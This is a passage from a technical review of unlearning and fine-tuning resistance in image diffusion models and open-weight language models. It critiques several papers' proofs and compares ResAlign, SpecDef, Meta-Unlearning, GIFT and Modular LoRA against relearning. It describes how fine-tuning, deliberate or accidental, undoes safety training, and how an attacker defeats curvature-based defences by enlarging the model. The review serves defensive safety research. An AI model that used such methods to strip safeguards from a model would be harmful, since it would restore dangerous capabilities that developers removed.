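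Fortunately, the model is simple enough that nobody needs a bound. If the fine-tuning pictures have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W L_t = 2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right), \qquad \Sigma_t = \alpha_t\Sigma + (1-\alpha_t) I$$

Perfect unlearning removes the first term in the erased directions, which leaves $P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W L_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$. This gradient does not depend on the fine-tuning data, so weight returns to the erased directions whatever the user trains on, even pictures that have nothing in common with the erased concept. This happens because every noisy image contains noise in every direction. A model that predicts no noise in the erased directions is always wrong there, and training corrects the error.

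So weight inevitably returns in this model, though not because of overlap. It is less clear that the concept returns with it. If $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the model's weight in a single erased direction is $w$, and harmful pictures have a variance of 1 in that direction, then the direction contributes $w^2 - 1.41w + 1$ to the harmful loss. This contribution is 1 after unlearning, when $w = 0$, and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at $w = 0.71$.

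Fine-tuning on pictures that vary just as much in the erased direction moves $w$ to 0.71, where it stays, and the model relapses fully. Fine-tuning on pictures that don't vary in that direction moves $w$ past 0.71 to 1.41. The harmful loss falls by half along the way and then returns to 1, because the model ends up treating everything in the erased direction as noise and removing it. A user who stops early could therefore end up with a more harmful model than one who trains for longer.

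The interpretation of the second bound is therefore misleading too. The weights move furthest when the fine-tuning pictures have little variance in the erased direction, but in that case the relapse is only temporary. The bound is also twice as large as the lemma it rests on implies. In a one-dimensional model whose only direction has been erased, with $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and no variance in the data, the printed formula gives a minimum change of 2.83, while the loss is lowest after a change of 1.41. The lemma also describes a step all the way to the lowest loss in the gradient's direction, and a user with a small learning rate may cover only a fraction of that distance.

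It is unknown how much of this applies to Stable Diffusion, as Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge. Real unlearning methods such as ESD and UCE steer a model towards some other prediction rather than zero noise, so the error that causes the relapse in the linear model may be absent. The linear model also has no prompts, so it can't represent a method that cuts the link between a name and a face. Fine-tuning brought back almost none of the celebrities erased with UCE, so even if some relapse is inevitable, it hardly matters in that case.

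Overlap is still a plausible explanation for the experimental results, even without a proof. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, more harmful output returned when the harmless pictures were closer to nudity, as one would expect if overlap mattered.

### Sharp and flat regions

Li and colleagues look at the area around the unlearned weights instead of the data. Their Proposition 1 is meant to explain why their unlearning method, ResAlign, withstands fine-tuning. It uses the negative of the harmful loss, $J(\theta) = -L_H(\theta)$, so $J$ rises when the model becomes more harmful again.

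Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \xi$, where $\xi = \sigma z$. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the move and $z$ is a random direction. For a small move, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$J(\theta + \xi) \approx J(\theta) + \nabla J(\theta)^\top \xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^\top H \xi$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The middle term is the slope of $J$ multiplied by the move, and the last term adds the effect of curvature. Li and colleagues assume that $z$ has mean zero and favours no direction, which in symbols is $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I/d$, with $d$ now the number of weights. The slope term then averages to zero, because every move is as likely as its opposite. What remains is

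$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta+\xi) - J(\theta)\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight, and it measures total curvature. For weight changes of a given size, the expected relapse is proportional to the trace.

Suppose that two unlearned models each have a single weight, $\theta = 0$, and a harmful loss of 1. Around that point, the harmful loss is $1 - 50\theta^2$ in the first model, a sharp peak, and $1 - 0.5\theta^2$ in the second, which is nearly flat. If fine-tuning moves the weight by 0.1 in either direction, the harmful loss falls to 0.5 in the first model and to 0.995 in the second, although no test before fine-tuning would have distinguished them. The formula gives the same answer, since the second derivatives of $J$ are 100 and 1 and $\sigma^2/2$ is 0.005.

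Li and colleagues suggest that models unlearned with earlier methods relapse because standard optimisers tend to end up in sharp regions. The evidence they cite for this tendency is indirect, because it comes from work on generalisation and robustness, some of it about large-batch training, rather than from unlearned image models.

A small trace doesn't guarantee a flat region, either. If $J$ has a curvature of 100 in one direction and −100 in another, the trace is zero, but a move of 0.1 in the first direction still raises $J$ by 0.5. Li and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote, but they expect ResAlign to avoid it because it simulates many kinds of fine-tuning, which should keep harmfulness low at least in the directions those simulations explore.

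The assumption that fine-tuning moves the weights at random is harder to defend. Random moves do almost no harm in a large model. For example, if a model has a million weights and $J$ has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the others, a random move of length 0.1 raises $J$ by an average of 0.0000005. A move of the same length in the curved direction raises it by 0.5, a million times as much. The increase in $J$ therefore depends heavily on whether the training data pushes the weights in that direction.

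Training data does push in particular directions, because that is how gradient descent works. Li and colleagues rely on this elsewhere in the same paper. To calculate how the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ depend on the starting point, they assume that

$$\theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta = -c\,\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data and $c$ is a constant that they set to 1. In this equation the data fixes the move completely. The slope term that vanished from Proposition 1 then comes back, and for a single small step with learning rate $\eta$ the harmful loss changes by approximately

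$$L_H(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_H(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_H(\theta)^\top \nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the product on the right is positive and harmless fine-tuning lowers the harmful loss. If they point in opposite directions, fine-tuning raises it, which strengthens the unlearning. Curvature determines the outcome only when the gradients are nearly perpendicular or the gradient of the harmful loss is close to zero.

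The experiments also suggest that the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights matters more than the distance. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ResAlign model with an extra term that rewarded the weights for moving away from their starting point. The inappropriate rate afterwards was 2.8 or 2.9 per cent on DreamBench++ and 5.1 or 5.2 per cent on DiffusionDB, depending on how they measured distance. With ordinary fine-tuning it had been 1.9 and 6.9 per cent, so the extra term made little difference. When they used the same term with sexually explicit training pictures, the rate was about 24 per cent. This is only one model, and one designed to be resistant, but the choice of pictures shouldn't have mattered if the weights had moved purely at random.

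Li and colleagues consider random movement a reasonable simplification because ResAlign trains against a wide range of simulated data and settings. That may be fair for an average over thousands of users with different pictures, but each user trains on one dataset, and results can differ widely between users. AdvUnlearn, for example, relapsed much more on DiffusionDB than on DreamBench++. Li and colleagues describe the proposition as a qualitative explanation, and it works well as one. If two models score the same today, the flatter one is probably the safer choice.

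### Whether a defence can do more than slow training down

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also fine-tune it on harmful data. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask what could stop such a person. They consider a defence better if it increases the number of training steps needed to reach a low loss on harmful data.

Their starting point is a standard result about gradient descent. Let $K$ be the smoothness constant of the loss, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. It is at least as large as the largest singular value of the Hessian, so a sharply curved loss has a large $K$. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $\theta_*$ a point where the gradient is zero. To bring the gradient down to a small size $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs

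$$\text{steps} \ge \frac{\left(K\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

The best possible method that uses only gradients needs fewer steps when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. It then needs $\sqrt{2K\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2/\epsilon} - 1$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss. If a defender makes $K$ 10,000 times larger, the earlier step count grows by a factor of 100 million and this one by a factor of 100. Both counts are enough to guarantee success, but a particular training run may need far fewer steps.

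The formulas suggest that a defender can slow an attacker by increasing either the distance to a harmful solution or the curvature. A defender could also try to trap training in a bad local minimum, but Rosati and colleagues argue that such traps are rare, hard to find and easy to escape. They also reject increasing the distance, leaving only curvature, because pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed.

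SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the singular values of a few weight matrices and compensates elsewhere in the network, so the model's output stays the same. Afterwards, any learning rate large enough to teach the model something also makes training diverge. With a multiplier of 10,000, every training run on hazardous biology questions broke the language model before it learned the answers. But SpecDef blocks training on harmless data too, so it doesn't help a developer who wants users to be able to fine-tune the model safely.

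The main theoretical result is a limit on all defences of this kind. Rosati and colleagues assume that the input data is bounded and that network components such as activation functions don't stretch their inputs much. Then only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's output intact. They also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, with an overhead that grows linearly with the added size.

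The experiment used a small language model with 360 million parameters. For multipliers of 100 thousand, 1 million and 10 million, the attacker needed a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large. So when the defence was a hundred times stronger, the attacker's model had to be only two and a half times as large. In the most extreme case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the same attack works against any method that tries to maximise training time on harmful data, but their proof covers only defences based on curvature. Their argument against increasing the distance to a harmful solution is based on past failures. A method that truly removed what the model knows would increase that distance, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

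The experiments give little reason to think one exists yet. Rosati and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B models protected by earlier unlearning and resistance methods and trained them on WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology. They also included Deep Ignorance, which filters hazardous material out of the data before the model is first trained. The table shows how many training steps some of the models needed, at four learning rates, to answer more than 60 per cent of the questions correctly. "Not reached" means the model was still below that level after 510 steps.

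| Model | Score before | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | not reached | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 41% | not tested | not tested | not reached | 126 |

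None of the ten methods in the full comparison prevented relearning at every learning rate, though most would have seemed successful if tested only at the lowest. At the higher rates, most of the models needed fewer than 70 steps to relearn. The original model is a useful reference because it also had to learn something new to get from 48 to 60 per cent. Compared with no unlearning, ELM delayed the attacker by at most about 30 steps. Deep Ignorance resisted relearning longest, but part of its advantage may come from its base model, which learns little at low rates even without the filtering.

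NPO-SAM tests flatness directly by adding a search for flat regions to NPO. It needed only 3 to 17 more steps than NPO. Rosati and colleagues would expect flattening to do little against a deliberate attack, because an attacker who trains on harmful data follows the slope of the harmful loss on purpose and can use a higher learning rate where the curvature is low. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' preference for a flat region, because they are mainly concerned with users who change the harmful loss by accident, and a flat region protects against that.

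### Does a reducible harmful loss mean a relapse?

A harmful loss is reducible if some further training would lower it, which is true of practically every model. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) found that no family of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. Even filtering that data out before training didn't stop the Deep Ignorance model from learning it within 126 steps. Reducibility therefore can't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, and the speed argument shows only that harmful output can return if someone tries to bring it back.

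Fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back harmful output if it also lowers the harmful loss. This is guaranteed only in the linear model, and only for a kind of unlearning that nobody uses. In a real network, a relapse becomes likely when the gradient from the harmless data points in a similar direction to the gradient of the harmful loss, as it probably does for pictures close to the erased concept. A sharp region makes any relapse larger but doesn't determine whether the harmless data causes one.

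The harmful loss can fall clearly while the output stays harmless. In the invented model with a gate and a store, the judge's limit was a strength $s$ of 0.4. Fine-tuning that raises $s$ from 0 to 0.3 cuts the harmful loss from 1 to 0.49, and every output is still harmless. Raising $s$ slightly further, to 0.41, lowers the loss only to 0.35, but the judge now rates the output harmful.

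## Experiments: unlearning designed to withstand fine-tuning

Standard unlearning does not account for later training, but several newer methods do. The best documented is ResAlign, by Li and colleagues. It fine-tunes temporary copies of the model during unlearning and corrects the original for any harm that returns in the copies.

### Adding the relapse to the objective

ResAlign starts from the usual two-term objective and adds a third term. As before, $J = -L_H$ rises when a model becomes more harmful, $R$ preserves ordinary image generation, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights after fine-tuning. The objective is

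$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[\,J(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - J(\theta)\,\right]$$

The bracket measures how much harmfulness fine-tuning brings back, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that counts.

The invented model with a gate $g$ and a store $k$ shows why this helps. With the gate closed, $J$ is −1 whether or not the store is empty. If harmless fine-tuning moves the gate to 0.5, $J$ rises to −0.25 for the model with a full store, so the bracket is 0.75. The bracket is zero for the model with an empty store.

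Once the gate is closed ($g = 0$), ordinary unlearning can't shrink the store, because the derivative of $J$ with respect to $k$, $2g(1 - gk)$, is zero. At the fine-tuned weights, where $g = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, the derivative is 0.5, so a gradient step shrinks the store.

Collecting terms gives the gradient that ResAlign needs:

$$(1-\beta)\,\nabla J(\theta) + \alpha \nabla R(\theta) + \beta\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_{\text{FT}})$$

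At $\beta = 1$ the first term vanishes, so the objective no longer directly discourages harmful output at the current weights. Li and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on DiffusionDB and measured an inappropriate rate of 24.1 per cent, compared with 6.1 to 9.6 per cent for values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Estimating the effect of fine-tuning without replaying it

The last term of the gradient is the difficult one, because $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ depends on $\theta$ through every step of the fine-tuning. For $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the chain rule gives

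$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta_{\text{FT}}) = \left(\frac{\partial \theta_{\text{FT}}}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla J(\theta_{\text{FT}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \theta_{\text{FT}}}{\partial \theta} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(I - \eta\, \nabla^2 L_{\text{FT}}(\theta^{(t)})\right)$$

Each factor contains the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at a different step, so an exact calculation has to store all the intermediate models and work backwards through them. Li and colleagues could do this for only three fine-tuning steps of Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

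They avoid the problem by treating the fine-tuned model as the solution of a simpler one:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}} \in \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards fitting the user's data and the second penalises moving away from the starting weights. A larger $\gamma$ lets the weights move further. The lowest value of this expression, as a function of $\theta$, is called the Moreau envelope of the fine-tuning loss.

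At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) + (\theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta)/\gamma = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ and applying the chain rule leads to a linear system:

$$(I + \gamma H)\,x = v$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, $v$ is the gradient of $J$ at the same point, and $x$ is the gradient that ResAlign needs. This gradient depends on the end point of the fine-tuning but not on the intermediate models.

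$H$ has one row and one column for every weight in the model, far too many to store or invert. ResAlign therefore solves the system by Richardson iteration, which starts from $x_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = v - \gamma H x_i$$

Standard software can compute the product $Hx_i$ without ever constructing $H$. ResAlign sets $\gamma = 1$ and stops after five rounds.

Suppose the model has a single weight, with $v = 1$ and $H = 0.5$. The exact answer is $1/1.5$, or 0.667, and the five rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688. If $H = 2$, the exact answer is 0.333, but the rounds give 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11. The iteration converges only if $\gamma$ times the curvature lies between −1 and 1 in every direction. Li and colleagues report that five rounds were enough in practice, and that training became less stable at larger values of $\gamma$, as expected from this condition.

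The envelope is also only a rough description of a short fine-tuning run. For plain gradient descent, $\gamma$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, which is at most 0.003 in ResAlign's simulations. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 exaggerates the effect of curvature in those runs, although Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradients, can move the weights much further than plain gradient descent.

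The experimental results are a better argument for the approximation. Using $x = v$, the result of the first round, is faster but assumes that any change to the starting weights carries over unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. This shortcut reduced training time from 58 minutes to 50 but raised the inappropriate rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB from 7 to 16 per cent.

### One outer iteration

A developer can't know what users will train on, so ResAlign draws a new dataset and new settings for each simulation. The settings cover three learning rates, four lengths from 5 to 30 steps, two loss functions, two optimisers, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. That makes 96 combinations, from which Li and colleagues removed some unstable ones. One outer iteration then proceeds as follows:

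1. Compute the gradients of $J$ and $R$ at the current weights and multiply them by $1-\beta$ and $\alpha$.
2. Draw a dataset and settings, copy the model, and fine-tune the copy.
3. Compute $v$ at the copy's weights and turn it into $x$ with five rounds of Richardson iteration.
4. Discard the copy, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with new data and settings.
5. Average the values of $x$, multiply by $\beta$, add the result to the gradient from step 1, and take one step with the original model.

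With three simulations per iteration, the procedure takes about an hour on one GPU. Using one simulation instead of three raised the inappropriate rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB from 6.8 to 9.2 per cent, while using five lowered it to 5.4 per cent and added about 16 minutes.

### How much came back

ResAlign brought the inappropriate rate of Stable Diffusion v1.4 down from 35.98 to 0.14 per cent. Full fine-tuning on harmless data then raised it to 1.86 per cent with DreamBench++ and 6.87 per cent with DiffusionDB. The retained safety gain for DiffusionDB is

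$$G = \frac{35.98 - 6.87}{35.98 - 0.14} \approx 81\%$$

ResAlign kept 95 per cent of its safety gain after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. On DiffusionDB, ESD kept 48 per cent of its gain and AdvUnlearn 18 per cent, so ResAlign is a large improvement over both methods.

The score also rose 49-fold on DiffusionDB, from 0.14 per cent, an increase of 6.7 percentage points. The ratio means little here, because the test has 931 prompts, and with one image per prompt the starting rate would be one or two flagged images.

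Measured by the unsafe score, ResAlign kept 72 per cent of its gain, rather than 81 per cent. The score rose from 0.33 to 5.5 per cent after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, compared with 18.5 per cent for the original model. The 72 per cent figure is less precise because it is based on only 200 prompts, but it is a reason not to treat 81 per cent as exact.

Personalising the unlearned model brought back almost no inappropriate output. Li and colleagues taught the model a particular dog with DreamBooth, artistic styles with CustomDiffusion, the Pokémon style with LoRA, and individual faces with SVDiff. Its inappropriate rate afterwards was between 0.11 and 0.50 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for the original model after the same training. ResAlign had never simulated fine-tuning with CustomDiffusion or SVDiff.

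These four tests compared ResAlign only with the original model, so some of the stability may come from the tests being mild. The Pokémon result is more convincing than the others because Kim and colleagues had seen ESD relapse after LoRA training on similar pictures.

ResAlign also worked on four other models, two of them community versions of Stable Diffusion XL. The table gives the rates of inappropriate images before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

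| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| AnythingXL | 1.5% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| PonyDiffusion | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The remaining harmfulness is similar to that of v1.4. Li and colleagues give no scores for these models before unlearning, so it is unknown how much of the safety gain survives fine-tuning.

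One set of LoRA results on v1.4 looks doubtful. Li and colleagues report 0.14 per cent after fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser on DreamBench++ and 6.87 per cent after doing so on DiffusionDB. The first figure is identical to the score before any fine-tuning, and the second to the result of full fine-tuning. This could be coincidence, or some numbers may have been entered in the wrong table.

### Varied training data matters most

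Li and colleagues added the parts of ResAlign one at a time and measured the inappropriate rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++:

| Version | Inappropriate rate |
|---|---|
| Without the gradient from simulated fine-tuning | 22.66% |
| With that gradient, but fixed data and settings | 18.26% |
| Varied data, fixed settings | 3.22% |
| Varied data and settings | 1.86% |

Varying the data accounts for 15 of the 21 points of improvement. The approximation that takes up most of the mathematics accounts for only 4 on its own.

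The simulated data may closely resemble the test data, because part of it comes from the same source as one of the two test datasets. Li and colleagues drew 100 prompts for the simulations from DiffusionDB, from a collection of explicit prompts called NSFW-56k, and from the harmful prompts they used for the unlearning itself, then generated images for these prompts. They checked by hand that no examples overlapped with the test dataset from the shared source.

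ResAlign's good results probably don't come from familiarity with the source, since it holds up better on DreamBench++, which is not one of the sources, than on DiffusionDB. The explicit prompts matter more for interpreting the method, because ResAlign also simulates fine-tuning on harmful material, and the ablation doesn't show whether harmless simulations alone would protect a model as well.

Varying the settings of the simulated fine-tuning helps mostly against kinds of fine-tuning that the simulations would otherwise leave out. A version trained only against LoRA scored 9.6 per cent after full fine-tuning, and one trained only against full fine-tuning scored 8.4 per cent after LoRA. The version trained against both scored 3.0 per cent after full fine-tuning and 5.1 per cent after LoRA. It also had the lowest score of the three after SVDiff, 3.6 per cent, although none of them had been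 trained against that method.

### When some of the data is harmful

A user's dataset may contain explicit pictures by accident or on purpose. To test the effect, Li and colleagues replaced varying shares of the harmless images, from none to all, with explicit ones. Every method, including ResAlign, became more harmful as the share grew. At 20 per cent, which is about 40 of the 200 images shown during training, most of the older methods were already approaching the original model's level of harmfulness. ResAlign scored clearly lower than the older methods at every share.

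Another experiment introduced the harmful material gradually, with 100 steps on harmless images, then 50 on milder explicit images and 50 on the full explicit set. ResAlign's score rose substantially only in the last stage. The rate of about 24 per cent mentioned earlier, after training on entirely explicit pictures, means that a third of the safety gain remained.

Li and colleagues think that perfect resilience to harmful data may be impossible. An attacker can treat the erased content as a new subject to teach the model, and diffusion models are good at learning new subjects from a few pictures. Developers have to preserve that ability if they want users to be able to personalise a model. ResAlign can still make relearning harder.

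### Distorted images that count as safe

Models trained with ResAlign often respond to risky prompts with a broken image, a problem that ResAlign's low scores don't reflect. By default, its unlearning loss simply trains the model to predict harmful pictures badly. Li and colleagues found bodies with muscle-like distortions, leftover noise, grid-shaped streaks across the whole image, and patches that looked like scales or mosaic. The type of damage varied between training runs with identical settings. They warn that some of these images may disturb viewers, such as people with a fear of clustered holes.

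Harmfulness measures count distorted images as harmless, and the image-quality scores don't reveal the distortion either. ResAlign's FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), is 18.18, close to the original model's 16.90. But Li and colleagues calculated it on captions of everyday scenes, which wouldn't be expected to produce distorted images.

Ordinary users could still encounter the damage, because harmless prompts that resemble the erased material can also trigger it. Li and colleagues note that refusing a borderline prompt in this way sometimes prevents an unsafe picture, but a user who asked for a portrait would still get an unusable image.

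The remedy is to replace the default loss with one that steers risky prompts towards a normal image. Li and colleagues tried the losses from ESD and from CA (concept ablation), which teaches a model to treat the unwanted concept like a chosen harmless one. They fine-tuned these two versions with LoRA:

| Unlearning loss in ResAlign | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | Gain retained, DiffusionDB |
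|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.14% | 1.86% | 6.87% | 81% |
| ESD | 6.10% | 8.20% | 11.82% | 81% |
| CA | 12.30% | 16.11% | 16.65% | 82% |

All three versions keep about the same share of their safety gain, but the ESD and CA versions remove less of the harmful output before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, about one risky prompt in nine still produces a flagged image with the ESD loss, and about one in six with the CA loss. A developer therefore has to accept either a larger number of harmful images or a larger number of broken ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because the default version's figures come from full fine-tuning.

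### Three other defences, and an ordinary method that rivals them

LCFDSD, which Pan and colleagues published in 2024, aims to stop people from retraining a model on harmful images. It pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless images further apart, so that learning one kind should help less with learning the other. It has two variants, noise guidance (NG) and latent transformation (LT). Li and colleagues applied both to a model already unlearned with ESD.

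Zheng and Yeh developed IMMA, also in 2024, to stop people from teaching a model a particular face or style without permission. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two competing levels of training. The lower level simulates a user teaching the model the forbidden concept, and the upper level searches for starting weights that make this teaching work poorly.

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) also simulate training on harmful images, but they aim to make the model lose related harmless abilities if someone actually trains it on such images. They call this self-destruction. For example, if an attacker trains the model to generate nudity, it should no longer be able to draw people well.

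Li and colleagues tested all three on harmless data, with the same prompts and classifier as for ResAlign. They also tested RECE, an ordinary unlearning method with no protection against fine-tuning.

| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | Gain retained, DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 81% |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% | 77% |
| IMMA | not given | 7.5% | 13.2% | at least 63% |
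| Meta-Unlearning | not given | 11.3% | 15.2% | at least 58% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 40% |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% | 43% |

RECE did better than every defence designed to withstand fine-tuning except ResAlign. Fine-tuning on DiffusionDB raised RECE's score by 7.3 points, only slightly more than ResAlign's 6.7. Much of ResAlign's advantage over RECE therefore comes from its lower starting score, which is partly due to a loss function that produces broken images. With the ESD loss, ResAlign's score after fine-tuning is 11.8 per cent, no better than RECE's.

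After fine-tuning on either dataset, LCFDSD did worse than plain ESD, the method it builds on. It also degraded ordinary images, with an FID of 47.21 for the NG variant and 31.69 for the LT variant. LCFDSD was designed to withstand fine-tuning on harmful data, so these results don't show that it fails at its intended task.

All the ResAlign results given here come from its developers, who also ran the competing methods. SPQR, the benchmark by Alam and colleagues, would be an obvious independent test, but the eleven methods they list in their overview of the field don't include ResAlign. Li and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so another group could run such a test.

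### How Meta-Unlearning behaves on harmless and harmful data

Gao and colleagues explain their method with an approximation for one simulated step of size $\tau$. In the notation used here, with $L_R$ for the loss on harmless images, the method minimises

$$-L_H(\theta) + \tau \lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\, \nabla L_H(\theta)^\top \nabla L_R(\theta)$$

The first term raises the loss on harmful images. The second makes the gradient of that loss small, so that relearning starts slowly. The third, with weight $\zeta$, makes the gradients for harmful and harmless images point in opposite directions, so that training on harmful images makes the model worse on harmless ones.

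Gao and colleagues designed the third term to resist attackers, but it should also help against accidental relapse, because harmless fine-tuning strengthens the unlearning when the two gradients oppose each other. They tracked the product of the two gradients in one layer while training a UCE-based version and found a noisy downward trend.

They tested their method on both kinds of data. The table gives the share of images that a nudity detector flagged, before and after 300 steps of fine-tuning. For the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, the detector flagged 97.2 per cent.

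| Unlearning method | Harmless data, ordinary | Harmless data, Meta-Unlearning | Harmful data, ordinary | Harmful data, Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (ESD-u, weak setting) | 6.3 → 14.8 | 0.0 → 4.2 | 6.3 → 34.5 | 0.0 → 26.1 |
| SDD | 1.4 → 18.3 | 0.0 → 7.7 | 1.4 → 54.2 | 0.0 → 48.6 |
| UCE | 16.9 → 26.8 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 16.9 → 36.6 | 1.4 → 25.4 |
| RECE | 4.9 → 7.7 | 4.2 → 5.6 | 4.9 → 22.5 | 4.2 → 13.4 |

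Meta-Unlearning clearly helps on harmless data, where the score still rises by 1 to 8 points. On harmful data, it delays relearning but doesn't prevent it. The increase for UCE is larger with Meta-Unlearning than without it (24 points instead of 20), and the increase for ESD is only slightly smaller (26 instead of 28). Most of Meta-Unlearning's advantage there comes from the lower starting score.

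All the percentages are multiples of 1/142, so the small differences for RECE on harmless data amount to a few pictures. After training on harmful data, ordinary RECE was safer than the Meta-Unlearning versions of the other three methods.

Self-destruction also seems to wear off as training continues. Gao and colleagues trained a UCE-based model on harmful images and asked it for a picture of a woman at each of the first 12 steps. The first picture had no human features. Later ones looked increasingly like women, but their quality was still low.

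Li and colleagues attribute ResAlign's better results partly to how it handles the gradient, because they believe that both IMMA and Meta-Unlearning use the shortcut $x = v$. However, Gao and colleagues describe Meta-Unlearning as following the gradient back through the simulated steps. Li and colleagues' other explanation, that Meta-Unlearning simulates fine-tuning with fixed data and settings, is more plausible. In their tests, Meta-Unlearning also took 12 hours to train, compared with one hour for ResAlign.

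### GIFT and the cost of blocking an attacker

GIFT, by Abdalla and colleagues, alternates between two kinds of training step without simulating an attack. One trains the whole image network on harmless pictures in the usual way. The other changes only the cross-attention layers, raising the loss on harmful pictures and replacing the network's internal representations of them with noise.

Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion v1.5 by training the defended model on explicit pictures, with 40 images split between the defence and the attack. When they then asked for explicit content, the model produced noise or failed images, whereas the model unlearned with ESD soon produced explicit content again. They report sample pictures but no harmfulness score for this test, so it is unknown how much harmfulness still increased.

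The tests on artistic styles show how the protection weakens as fine-tuning continues. An ESD model had relearned Van Gogh's style by step 100. GIFT's model produced no Van Gogh-like images until about step 600, when it began to copy its training pictures. When prompted for a cat in Van Gogh's style, it produced something like a training picture, without the cat. That is a reasonable success for a style, but copies of explicit training pictures would still be harmful.

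They used harmless data mainly to check whether users could still teach the protected model new things. GIFT did much better than IMMA, which blocked the harmful content but also made the model bad at learning harmless subjects. This may partly explain IMMA's fairly good scores in the tests by Li and colleagues, since a model that learns little from harmless data also has less opportunity to relapse.

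After protecting a model with GIFT, Abdalla and colleagues trained it for another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains. The model then resisted training on explicit content better than before. They don't know why, and they tried only one harmless prompt.

### Modular LoRA keeps the safety training out of reach

Kim and colleagues change the order of operations instead of the unlearning loss. To keep the user's LoRA from learning to cancel the safety LoRA, Modular LoRA detaches the safety LoRA, trains the user's LoRA on the original model, and adds both afterwards:

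$$W^* = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ the safety LoRA and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ the user's LoRA.

Their main experiments use only harmless data. With ESD as the unlearning method, 4.5 per cent of images showed exposed body parts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with Modular LoRA, the share was 2.5 per cent for Pokémon, 7.3 per cent for Naruto and 8.5 per cent for Danbooru. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on Danbooru raised it to 25.3 per cent. Compared with the original model fine-tuned on Danbooru, Modular LoRA kept 92 per cent of the reduction achieved by unlearning, and ordinary LoRA kept 57 per cent. With SDD instead of ESD, the share fell slightly on all three datasets, from 3.7 per cent to between 1.5 and 2.3 per cent.

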